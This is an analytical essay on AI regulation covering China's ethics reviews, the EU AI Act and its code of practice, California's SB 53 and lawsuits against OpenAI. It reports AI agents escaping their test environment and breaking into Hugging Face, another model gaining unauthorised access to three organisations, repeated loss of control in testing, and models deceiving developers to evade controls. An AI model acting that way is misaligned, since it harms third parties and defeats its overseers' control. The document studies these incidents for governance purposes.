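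Provincial authorities had to carry out at least three expert reviews during the pilot. Three reviews can reveal a confusing form or a deadline that is too short, but they are too few to show how strict the panels are. Even if experts would refuse three in ten listed projects in the long run, the first three would all pass about a third of the time. The ministry also promised successful regions publicity and favourable funding, which may encourage cities to report smooth reviews instead of difficult ones.

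The results of these reviews do not seem to be public yet. To judge enforcement, outsiders would need to know how many projects the ethics committees had refused or changed, and how many developers the authorities had punished for avoiding review. If the government published the annual reports, they could supply the first two numbers.

### Stopping a project before it causes harm

The main advantage of ethics review is that it can stop a project before it does harm. A committee can stop the Chengdu company before its system ranks any patients, when the design is still easy to change. ACM can expel a member and a regulator can fine a company, but usually only after something has gone wrong.

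If the system later harms rural patients, an investigator can also check the review record to see whether the company foresaw the danger and what it promised to do about it. The Chinese rules let the committee suspend the work, whereas the White House accord specifies no consequence for a bad audit.

The ethics committee belongs to the company whose projects it reviews. An employee who votes against a project may be opposing the manager who decides their pay. The rules require outside members but don't set a minimum number or prevent the company from choosing people it expects to be friendly. Review boards in American medical research are similar. They need at least five members, only one of whom must have no tie to the institution. Rejection may be harder on a start-up than on a hospital, though, because a hospital can usually do without one experiment and a start-up may have nothing else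 to sell.

The expert panel partly addresses this objection for listed projects. For other projects, the provincial authority could randomly choose the outside members from a pool of qualified people, and approval could require at least one of their votes.

Independent members still need to understand the projects they review. Liu Junrong, who heads a humanities and social sciences institute at Guangzhou Medical University, told a Chinese science newspaper that the ability of ethics committees varied widely between institutions (Zhang (2026), in *AI与伦理*). He wanted committees without the right specialists to at least bring in independent advisers. In July developers launched an upgraded AI system for ethics reviews that now covers medical AI (CCTV News' *伦理协同规则 中国人工智能治理走在最前沿* (2026)). Such software may help a little, for example by spotting a missing consent form, but a committee that doesn't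 understand a project will also struggle to notice when the software has misjudged it.

Critics worry more about the broad wording. Threats to "public order" could include an AI system that crashes a city's traffic lights or one that helps tenants organise a protest. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, in its introduction to an earlier draft, describes the reviews as a check that technology does not undermine the "Communist Party-led social order". This is CSET's interpretation, not the regulation's wording, but it is consistent with the Chinese authorities' routine censorship of political criticism.

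The list of high-risk projects makes this reading more plausible. It includes any system that can mobilise public opinion, whether by spreading lies or accurate reports of corruption. Software that runs thousands of fake accounts deserves review, but freedom of expression is not among the six criteria, so a committee has no clear basis for defending a news service that criticises the government. A company's own committee also seems very unlikely to refuse a surveillance system that the police have ordered.

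This is a strong objection to China's list but a much weaker one to ethics review in general, because another government could keep the deadlines, the outside experts and the power to stop a project, but write a narrower list and add free expression to the criteria. It would also need courts that could overrule the reviewers.

The remaining objection is cost. Suppose the Chengdu company spends 3 million yuan a month and cannot start work until both reviews finish. If the reviews take the full 30 days each, one after the other, and the engineers have no other work, the delay costs about 6 million yuan. A large company could move its engineers to another project and lose far less.

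The Measures soften this in several ways. Two committee members can use a simplified procedure to review a project whose risks are no greater than those of daily life, though any doubt or disagreement sends it back to a full meeting. Organisations that work together may accept one another's reviews. Small firms can use a service centre instead of running their own committee, and the government promises them extra support. But a centre that depends on fees from developers would have a reason to be lenient, so provinces should check a sample of its approvals. The Measures at least forbid a centre to carry out both reviews of the same project.

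### Earlier evidence from Stanford

Without results from China, some of the best evidence on this kind of review comes from Stanford University. In 2020 it began to require an ethics statement from researchers applying to one of its AI grant programmes. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues describe the first year in *Ethics and society review* (2021).

The scheme fills a gap in American research rules. Boards that protect human subjects look at the risks to a study's participants, but under federal regulations they are not supposed to consider the possible long-range effects of applying its results. A team could therefore get approval to build a model that predicts which parents will neglect their children, even if social workers might later use it to investigate poor families unfairly.

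Stanford's applicants had to describe such risks to society and explain how they would reduce them. A panel of academics from different fields read the statements and could ask for more work. The university held back the grant until this process was complete. In the terms used earlier, this is a contractual bond, and it was easy to enforce because the researchers wanted the money.

The panel reviewed 41 proposals and sent 16 back for further discussion, including all six of the largest. Its most common concerns were harm to minority groups, failure to involve the people the research would affect, possible misuse, and unrepresentative data.

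Of 26 researchers who answered a survey, 15 (58 percent) said the process had influenced the design of their project, and all 26 were willing to go through it again. This is encouraging, since academics don't usually welcome extra paperwork. But with so few respondents, the true share reporting an influence could plausibly be anywhere from 37 to 77 percent.

The researchers were also judging their own behaviour, and some may have wanted to please a university that funded them. There was no comparison group, so some might have made the same changes anyway. The study didn't measure whether the finished projects harmed fewer people. A company whose main product fails a review may go bankrupt, so it has a much stronger reason to hide the risks than a professor who could lose a small grant and can often apply elsewhere.

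China has enough AI projects to run a better test. A province could take several hundred that only just qualify for the simplified procedure, randomly assign half to full committee review, and compare the two groups' design changes, delays and reported injuries over the next two years.

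## The European Union's AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans some uses of AI and attaches legal duties to others. It leaves most decisions about whether a project may start to the company, whereas in China ethics committees make them. The Act grew out of ethics guidelines that carried no penalties.

### How seven requirements became law

In March 2018 the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, an independent body that advises the European Commission, proposed a set of ethical principles for AI. TU Delft's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes the group's statement as the cornerstone of the later guidelines. A separate group of experts, which the Commission appointed in June 2018, published those guidelines in April 2019, with seven requirements for trustworthy AI and a checklist. The Commission invited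 companies, research institutes and public authorities to test the checklist, according to Digitalisation World's *Commission takes forward its work on ethics guidelines*, but nobody had to use it.

The AI Act places duties on providers, who develop an AI system or model and put it on the market, and on deployers, the organisations that use it. Most of the seven requirements became duties only for "high-risk" systems, such as AI for hiring, credit scoring, marking exams and policing, and safety components of products such as medical devices.

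| Requirement in 2019 | Main articles | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | 14, 26 | Staff can understand, overrule and stop a high-risk system |
| Technical robustness and safety | 9, 15 | The provider manages risks and reaches a suitable level of accuracy and security |
| Privacy and data governance | 10 | The provider controls the quality of its data, and privacy law still applies |
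| Transparency | 13, 50 | Deployers get instructions, and people learn when they are dealing with AI |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 10, 16 | The provider looks for bias and makes the system accessible to disabled people |
| Societal and environmental well-being | 95 | Very little, since Article 95 only encourages voluntary codes |
| Accountability | 12, 17, 99 | The system keeps logs, the provider manages quality, and breaches bring penalties |

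The 2019 guidelines called for human oversight of every AI system. They described several forms of oversight, from approving each decision to deciding whether to use the system at all. Article 14 covers only high-risk systems but sets more specific design requirements. The people overseeing a system must be able to interpret its output, overrule it and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

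The Chengdu company's hospital system would be high-risk in Europe, because the Act's list includes systems that rank emergency patients. Having a nurse confirm each ranking with a click might spare the company an expert review in China, but it would not remove the European duties. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum time for checking each ranking, so a regulator would struggle to prove a breach. The Act is much more exact about face recognition and similar systems that identify people at a distance. Two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can exempt police and border authorities.

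The guidelines recommended assessing the effects on fundamental rights wherever a system might threaten them, but the Act requires this assessment mainly from public bodies, companies that provide public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. However, people seriously affected by a high-risk system's decision can now demand an explanation of the system's role in it.

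Article 10 contains most of the Act's requirements on non-discrimination. The data used to develop a high-risk system must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. The provider must also look for, and take steps to correct, biases that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to discrimination that EU law forbids. For example, the provider of a hiring tool trained on ten years of CVs from a mostly male firm would have to check whether the tool marks women down.

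Lawmakers added a permission, absent from the guidelines, to process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect bias. Without that data, a provider can't easily tell whether its tool disproportionately rejects minority applicants. The amendments in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extend the permission to deployers, and to systems and models that are not high-risk, under the same strict safeguards.

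The guidelines also encouraged companies to hire people from diverse backgrounds and to consult those a system would affect. The Act includes both ideas only as suggestions for voluntary codes. Its duty on bias is also narrower than the guidelines' approach. A tool that marks applicants down for living in a poor district could be unfair without clearly breaking discrimination law. Article 10 also sets no maximum gap in error rates between groups.

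### What the Act forbids

The Act's clearest ethical rules are its prohibitions, because no amount of testing or paperwork makes a forbidden practice lawful. Since February 2025 Article 5 has banned the use of AI for:

- manipulating or deceiving people in ways that cause significant harm
- exploiting people's age, disability or poverty with the same result
- scoring people on their behaviour or character and then treating them badly in an unrelated setting, or out of proportion to what they did
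- predicting that someone will commit a crime purely from a profile or personality traits
- building face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- inferring race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation from biometric data
- identifying people live in public places for the police, with exceptions such as searches for missing people.

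Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for this purpose, as well as general image generators if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and the provider has no reasonable safeguards against it.

These bans still leave room for argument. A shop that uses AI to manipulate a customer into an overpriced phone contract may say that the harm was not significant. But a company can understand most of the bans without a lawyer. The highest fine for breaking them is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is more.

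### A voluntary code with a law behind it

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. All providers of these models have documentation and copyright duties, with some exemptions for open models. The Act adds duties for models that pose "systemic risk", roughly the frontier models, and presumes this risk when training takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. According to CSET, providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure.

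These duties are short and general, so the Commission had 13 independent experts write a code of practice, which it published in July 2025. The Transparency chapter contains a standard form for documenting a model. The Copyright chapter covers how a provider respects the rights of authors and artists. The Safety and Security chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk, has ten commitments, ranging from testing to incident reports.

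The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta did not sign any of it and complained that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" (Euronews, 2025). Large Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek are also missing from the list.

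Signing the code is voluntary, but Meta is still legally bound by the Act despite refusing to sign. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider that doesn't sign must show another way that it complies, for instance by comparing its own measures with the code's. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models. For signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the code.

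A signatory can withdraw from the code at any time, just as Google could delete its weapons pledge. Google had no remaining obligations after that, but a company that leaves the code would still have to meet every duty in the Act and find a new way to prove compliance. Even following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the code's stated objectives, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Code of Practice Explorer*.

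The safety chapter gives takeover a prominent place. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, lists four risks that signatories must always manage: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Discrimination is not on the list, but signatories must consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for further dangers. They have more freedom to conclude that a model does not pose these risks.

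### Who answers for a risk inside the company

Commitment 8 of the safety chapter concerns who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets this commitment based on its wording, context and purpose, and compares it with good practice in other safety-critical industries. The report concentrates on Measure 8.1 as the part most in need of clarification. This measure sets out four responsibilities, and the code gives examples of who might hold them.

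| Responsibility | Possible holder | Main task |
|---|---|---|
| Risk oversight | A risk committee of the board | Supervise how the company handles risk |
| Risk ownership | The head of research or product | Manage the risks that the work creates |
| Risk support and monitoring | A chief risk officer | Help the owners and check on them |
| Risk assurance | The head of internal audit | Tell the board whether the system works |

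Suppose that two weeks before a launch, testers find that a model sometimes breaks out of its test environment. The head of product is responsible for the risk and must fix the fault or delay the launch. The chief risk officer checks whether the fix works. Under the code's standard arrangement, this officer must not also run research or product development, so nobody checks their own launch. The internal auditor examines whether everyone followed the company's procedures, and the board committee can question all three.

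Measure 8.2 requires the company to provide staff, money, information and computing power, which the risk officer would need to rerun the tests. Measure 8.3 requires a healthy risk culture. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lists signs of such a culture, including anonymous surveys in which staff feel comfortable raising concerns, and no retaliation against anyone who takes well-founded concerns about systemic risk to the authorities.

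Commitment 8 is a clear improvement on the White House accord, which promises safety staff enough power but doesn't specify which posts must be separate. But it doesn't give the chief risk officer a veto. The company must decide whether to proceed by applying its own criteria for acceptable risk, and if those are loose, the head of product can overrule a worried colleague without breaching the code. A stronger version would let the risk officer block a launch until the board committee had voted on it and recorded its reasons.

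### What the AI Office has done with its powers

The AI Office, part of the Commission, has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), it can demand documents, get access to a model for evaluation, require a provider to reduce a risk, and in serious cases have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It can also fine providers up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, it can fine a provider just for refusing a request for information.

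The European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and reserves its formal powers for cases where those are not sufficient. Its AI Office nevertheless sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Spanish blog TIC's en la Web reports that more than thirty providers received requests, some about safety and others about copyright and transparency. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. It does not appear to have fined anyone or ordered a model off the market yet.

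The hardest test so far concerns the hacking incidents that preceded the White House accord. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office questioned the two companies after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The questions concerned an OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model that gained unauthorised access to three organisations.

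*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such cases. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, which might include an agent escaping from a test. But Article 55 requires providers to deal with systemic risks that stem from a model's development as well as its sale and use. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI's incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Lawmakers should settle this soon, since a model can do as much damage during a test as after its release.

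Signatories have promised to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. But Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had heard about the Hugging Face hack from a company blog post. National governments, which will enforce most of the rules on high-risk systems, are further behind. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 had told the Commission which authority would be the contact point.

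### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

High-risk systems were due to come under the Act's main duties in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus came into force six days before that deadline and moved it.

| Duty | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
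| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems sold before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

The European Parliament and Council explain that compliance became a heavier burden than expected because both the national authorities and the technical standards that companies need were late. This is a fair reason for some delay, since a company can hardly prove that its data is "sufficiently representative" while experts still disagree about how to measure that.

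However, the delay will have effects long after 2027, because the rules apply to a system already on the market only if its design later changes significantly. A provider could start selling a hiring tool in November 2027, leave its design unchanged, and avoid most of the new duties for it indefinitely. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

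The AI Office can already fine a developer that neglects the risk of losing control of a frontier model, but under the new timetable the Act's duties on bias will not protect job applicants until December 2027. Late standards explain this order better than any decision that takeover matters more. Existing laws on discrimination and privacy also protect applicants in the meantime, whereas hardly any older law dealt with loss of control.

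### A worked fine

Suppose a developer with an annual turnover of $20 billion skips a required test and saves $50 million. The highest possible fine is 3 percent of turnover, or $600 million. By the deterrence inequality, that fine deters the developer if the chance of being caught is more than 50/600, or about 8 percent. The required chance rises quickly as the fine falls.

| Fine as a share of turnover | Amount | Chance of being caught needed to deter |
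|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | $600 million | above 8 percent |
| 1 percent | $200 million | above 25 percent |
| 0.5 percent | $100 million | above 50 percent |
| 0.25 percent | $50 million | no chance is high enough |

Actual fines may well be far below the ceiling. The Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and keep the fine proportionate to the gravity and length of the breach. It also takes account of promises made under the code. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect smaller fines. A company that corrects the fault during a compliance dialogue may pay nothing, and a fined company can ask the EU's Court of Justice to reduce the amount.

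Privacy law offers a guide to how large fines might be. Facebook's parent company received a €1.2 billion fine in 2023, a little over a quarter of the legal maximum of 4 percent of turnover. At the same fraction of the maximum, the hypothetical developer would pay roughly $170 million, and the chance of being caught would have to exceed about 30 percent.

The developer may also gain much more from skipping the test than the test would have cost. If skipping it let the developer launch a month before a rival and earn an extra $700 million, even a guaranteed fine at the ceiling would not deter it. The power to withdraw a model from the European market matters more in this case. If a quarter of the developer's sales were in Europe, it would lose more than $400 million in revenue every month.

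### Four objections

Companies' first complaint is about cost. Documentation and risk management take a good deal of work whether a product has a hundred customers or a million, so they burden small firms most. But the most demanding duties fall on developers that can afford them. The $50 million test costs the hypothetical developer a quarter of one percent of its turnover. The code lets smaller companies give less detail in their safety reports, and the Digital Omnibus partly addresses the complaint by letting more of them use simplified quality controls.

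Vague standards are a more serious problem. The code defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing risk, a definition that will settle few disputes. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that providers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate biological risks. They use different methods and baselines, so the AI Office has difficulty comparing their results.

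Other parts of the code are more specific. It describes the outside attackers as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months, a budget of up to €1 million and no existing access to the company, which is enough detail for a security team to rehearse such an attack. Providers must report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a death within ten. The AI Office could be as specific about biology by publishing one set of tests that every provider must run alongside its own.

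Exact rules become outdated quickly, though, and critics already think European law adapts too slowly. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and lawmakers had to add the rules on general-purpose models later. The code is easier to revise, but the AI Office only has to review it every two years, and developers may replace a frontier model several times in that time. The requirement to use "state-of-the-art" methods helps because it becomes stricter as methods improve. Reviewing the numbers and test lists every year, while leaving the general duties unchanged, would help more.

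The last objection is that industry had too much influence on the code. *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained 16 commitments on systemic risk, and the final version has ten. That doesn't show that companies got the other six removed, because the drafters were also trying to simplify the text and could have merged some. The drafters were independent, more than a thousand interested parties commented, and CSET judges that the safety chapter goes far beyond current industry practice.

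Industry still influences the code indirectly. Companies must agree to sign each new version, so drafters who want signatures have a reason to avoid terms the largest developers would refuse. If a code proves inadequate, the Act lets the Commission set common rules that apply without companies' signatures.

### The ethics group's 2026 statement

On 16 November 2026 the European Group on Ethics addressed AI again, in a joint statement with the Commission's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors. In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, the two groups argue that traditional guard rails are no longer enough and advise against compromising existing legislation. They want the EU to enforce the AI Act effectively, with safety and security as absolute preconditions for developing and deploying AI.

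The two groups would let low-risk applications advance faster but require stronger tests and human oversight for systems that are highly autonomous or hard to reverse. They also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI without depending on the companies that make it. The AI Office can demand access to a model, but it needs enough skilled staff to examine one. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) notes criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

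The statement is advice, so the Commission can ignore it, as it could have ignored the group's principles in 2018. One of its recommendations, that regulators learn from near misses as aviation authorities do, would be easy to adopt. Under the code, signatories report patterns of near misses only as part of their analysis of a serious incident, so a model that almost escaped ten times might never appear in a report. The next version of the code could require every signatory to send the AI Office a list of near misses each quarter.

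## California's law on published safety frameworks

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, requires each large AI developer to write its own safety rules and makes it illegal to break them. The European Union instead wrote developers' duties into law and then had experts draft a code to explain them. SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, had sponsored a stricter bill, SB 1047, a year earlier. That bill would have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

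### Which companies and which dangers

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the law's full text. The law defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue.

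SB 53 requires only large developers to write a framework. Smaller developers must publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the law penalizes only large developers for violations. A start-up that had raised billions from investors but sold very little could therefore ignore these duties without risking a fine under the Act.

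A threshold based on computing power is easy to apply, but it will miss a growing number of dangerous models as developers learn to train them with less of it. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

The framework must address catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model does one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commits a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user.

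An AI takeover would clearly meet the definition, but most present harms would not. The definition excludes a hiring model that rejected 100,000 applicants because of their race, although other California laws cover discrimination. It also excludes a model that put a million people out of work. The Act mentions workers' interests mainly in its whistleblower rules and its plans for a public computing cluster, which depend on future funding.

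### What a framework must contain

A large developer must publish its framework online, follow it and review it at least once a year. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics:

- using national and international standards and industry best practice
- setting and testing the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk
- applying safeguards based on the results
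- reviewing the tests and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house
- using outside assessors
- updating the framework
- protecting unreleased model weights
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- making sure that staff carry out these procedures
- managing the risks of the company's own use of its models, including a model that gets around oversight.

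The Act sets no minimum standard for most of these topics. A company could promise outside assessors a month with every new model, or promise to consult them "where appropriate", and either would count as describing an approach.

When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role outsiders played in them. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from in-house use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, lawmakers amended the bill to remove assessments of in-house use from the public disclosure rules.

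### A promise the company can rewrite

Before SB 53, a regulator who wanted to punish a company for breaking a safety promise usually had to treat the promise as a misleading statement to consumers. Under SB 53, California's attorney general only has to show that a large developer failed to follow its own framework. If a developer promises a month of outside testing in its framework but releases the model after a week, it has broken the law even if no customer read the document. This is a considerable improvement on the White House accord, which has no penalty for a company that ignores its own controls.

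However, the company also decides what to promise, and the most precise promises are the riskiest, as with the accord's audits. Its lawyers therefore have good reason to remove every number from the draft.

A large developer can also weaken its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. If Anthropic's promise to pause had been part of such a framework, the company could still have withdrawn it by publishing its reasons. The 30-day window may let a developer change a rule, release a model the next day and disclose the change four weeks later, although its report on the new model would still have to come out on time. Lawmakers could prevent this by letting a weakened framework apply only to models whose training starts after it is published.

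A dispute over an OpenAI model shows how much a framework's wording matters. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog, the Midas Project, had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, the first OpenAI model rated "high" risk for cybersecurity under the company's own framework. The Midas Project argued that this rating required extra safeguards against the model misbehaving. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act alone for long periods, and that it was "confident in our compliance". A court could settle the dispute by interpreting the framework, but OpenAI could also reword the requirement before its next release.

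The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states. New York followed with the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. Amendments then brought the act close to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and creates an oversight office within New York's Department of Financial Services. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, down from $10 million and $30 million in the bill the legislature originally passed.

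### Incidents and whistleblowers

California requires every frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The law defines a reportable incident narrowly. A developer must report the theft of a frontier model's weights, or a loss of control over a model, only if it causes death or injury. The developer must also report harm from a catastrophic risk. If a model deceives the developer to get around its controls, the developer must report this only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. Near misses can therefore go unreported, although reports of them might help the state prevent the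 first deaths.

The public will learn little from the reports, which are exempt from California's public records law. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual summary of them without names.

The state therefore relies heavily on employees to report breaches. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager that the company has broken the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The second ground is valuable because it covers dangerous activities that are legal.

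If a company fires a tester a month after she reports that it skipped a promised test, she must show that her report more likely than not contributed to the decision. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway. If she wins, the court can order the company to pay her legal fees. A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with its directors every quarter, withholding each report from any director accused in it.

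The new rules don't protect contractors, whom lawmakers removed from the bill. Employees outside the safety team must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report illegal conduct but may not protect those who report dangers that no law forbids. The Act also doesn't protect disclosures to journalists.

### The million-dollar ceiling

Only the attorney general can sue for the Act's civil penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million. An earlier version of the bill would have allowed up to $10 million.

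A developer might save $50 million by skipping a test it promised in its framework. Even if the state were certain to discover the omission (*p* = 1 in the deterrence inequality), the fine would be at most one-fiftieth of the saving. The original $10 million maximum would also have been too low to deter this breach, but the European ceiling could deter a large developer from it.

If the company also published a false report that it had run the test, that would be a second violation, bringing the total to $2 million. The Act doesn't specify whether releasing five versions of a model without the test would count as one violation or five. The table shows what it would take for various consequences to outweigh the $50 million, assuming the state discovers either everything or nothing.

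| Consequence | If detection is certain | If the chance of detection is one in four |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 penalties of $1 million each | 51 violations | 201 violations |
| RAISE Act penalties of $1 million, then $3 million each | 18 violations | 68 violations |
| Penalties of $2,500 each under California's Unfair Competition Law | Over 20,000 violations | Over 80,000 violations |
| A fall in the value of a company worth $500 billion | Over 0.01 percent | Over 0.04 percent |
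| Giving up the $50 million and paying one $1 million penalty | Enough | Not enough |

The Unfair Competition Law looks the most promising for prosecutors, since a popular chatbot has millions of users in California and misleading a small fraction of them could be enough. But the attorney general would have to show that the company's statements were likely to deceive people, which is part of the difficulty SB 53 was meant to remove.

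A fall in the company's market value could also easily exceed the saving. But investors might not care about a skipped test unless it led to an accident, and some might welcome an earlier launch.

Making the company give up its gain is the most direct remedy, but this deters a breach only if the company is almost certain to be caught. With an added penalty of $1 million, the chance of detection would have to be above 98 percent. California could instead raise the maximum penalty to ten times what the company saved, which would deter this breach if the chance of detection were above 10 percent.

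Some developers will keep their promises without any of this, because their staff believe in the tests or their business customers insist on them. A large customer could write the framework into its contract and demand a refund after a breach. For these developers, SB 53 is useful mainly because it lets everyone read what they have promised.

### The Hugging Face lawsuits

The hacking incident that preceded the White House accord has led to lawsuits that test what else California's laws can do. In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face told it days later.

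Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST is representing itself, although Duball called the case a class action. Hugging Face is not a party. LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's anti-hacking law and brings the claim under the Unfair Competition Law, which lets private parties ask a court to stop illegal business practices. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the group wants an order forbidding OpenAI or its agents from accessing computers without authorisation, and is not seeking damages.

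LASST must first show that it can sue, which requires a private party to have lost money or property. It relies on the staff time and money it diverted to deal with the hack. This argument is plausible because in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) the state's Supreme Court accepted staff time that an association had diverted to counter an insurer's policy, though time spent preparing the lawsuit itself does not count.

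Proving what OpenAI knew may be harder. The anti-hacking law punishes people who "knowingly" access a computer without permission, and OpenAI apparently didn't know about the attack while it was happening. LASST alleges that employees or officers either knew or were wilfully blind, meaning they deliberately avoided finding out. It points to OpenAI's decision to run hacking tests without the classifiers that normally block high-risk cyber activity. That was certainly risky, but a court may decide that even serious carelessness doesn't amount to knowledge.

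OpenAI called the Hugging Face episode "a serious incident" but said the lawsuit was "completely without merit". It can't escape liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own, because AB 316, a separate California law that Newsom signed in 2025, bars defendants from using that defence. Duball's report attributes this rule to SB 53, which doesn't contain it. AB 316 doesn't prove LASST's case, because it doesn't show that a person at OpenAI knew about the access.

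California's own lawsuit followed on 16 November. Attorney General Rob Bonta had served a subpoena on OpenAI in September as part of a formal investigation, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In its complaint, the state accuses OpenAI of replying mostly with public information and redacted documents. The state also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

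The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists unfair competition and public nuisance as legal grounds, but not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about how closely it supervised its tests, which is very close to what SB 53 forbids. Attorney General Bonta may have chosen the older laws because they offer more remedies. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state wants an injunction, the surrender of profits and $2,500 for each violation. At that rate, the total for more than 400 violations would exceed $1 million, the largest single penalty under SB 53.

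A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the whole community, such as public safety. California cities and counties used this doctrine against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. OpenAI's case is less straightforward because much of the danger from its tests lies in future incidents, whereas the lead was already in people's houses.

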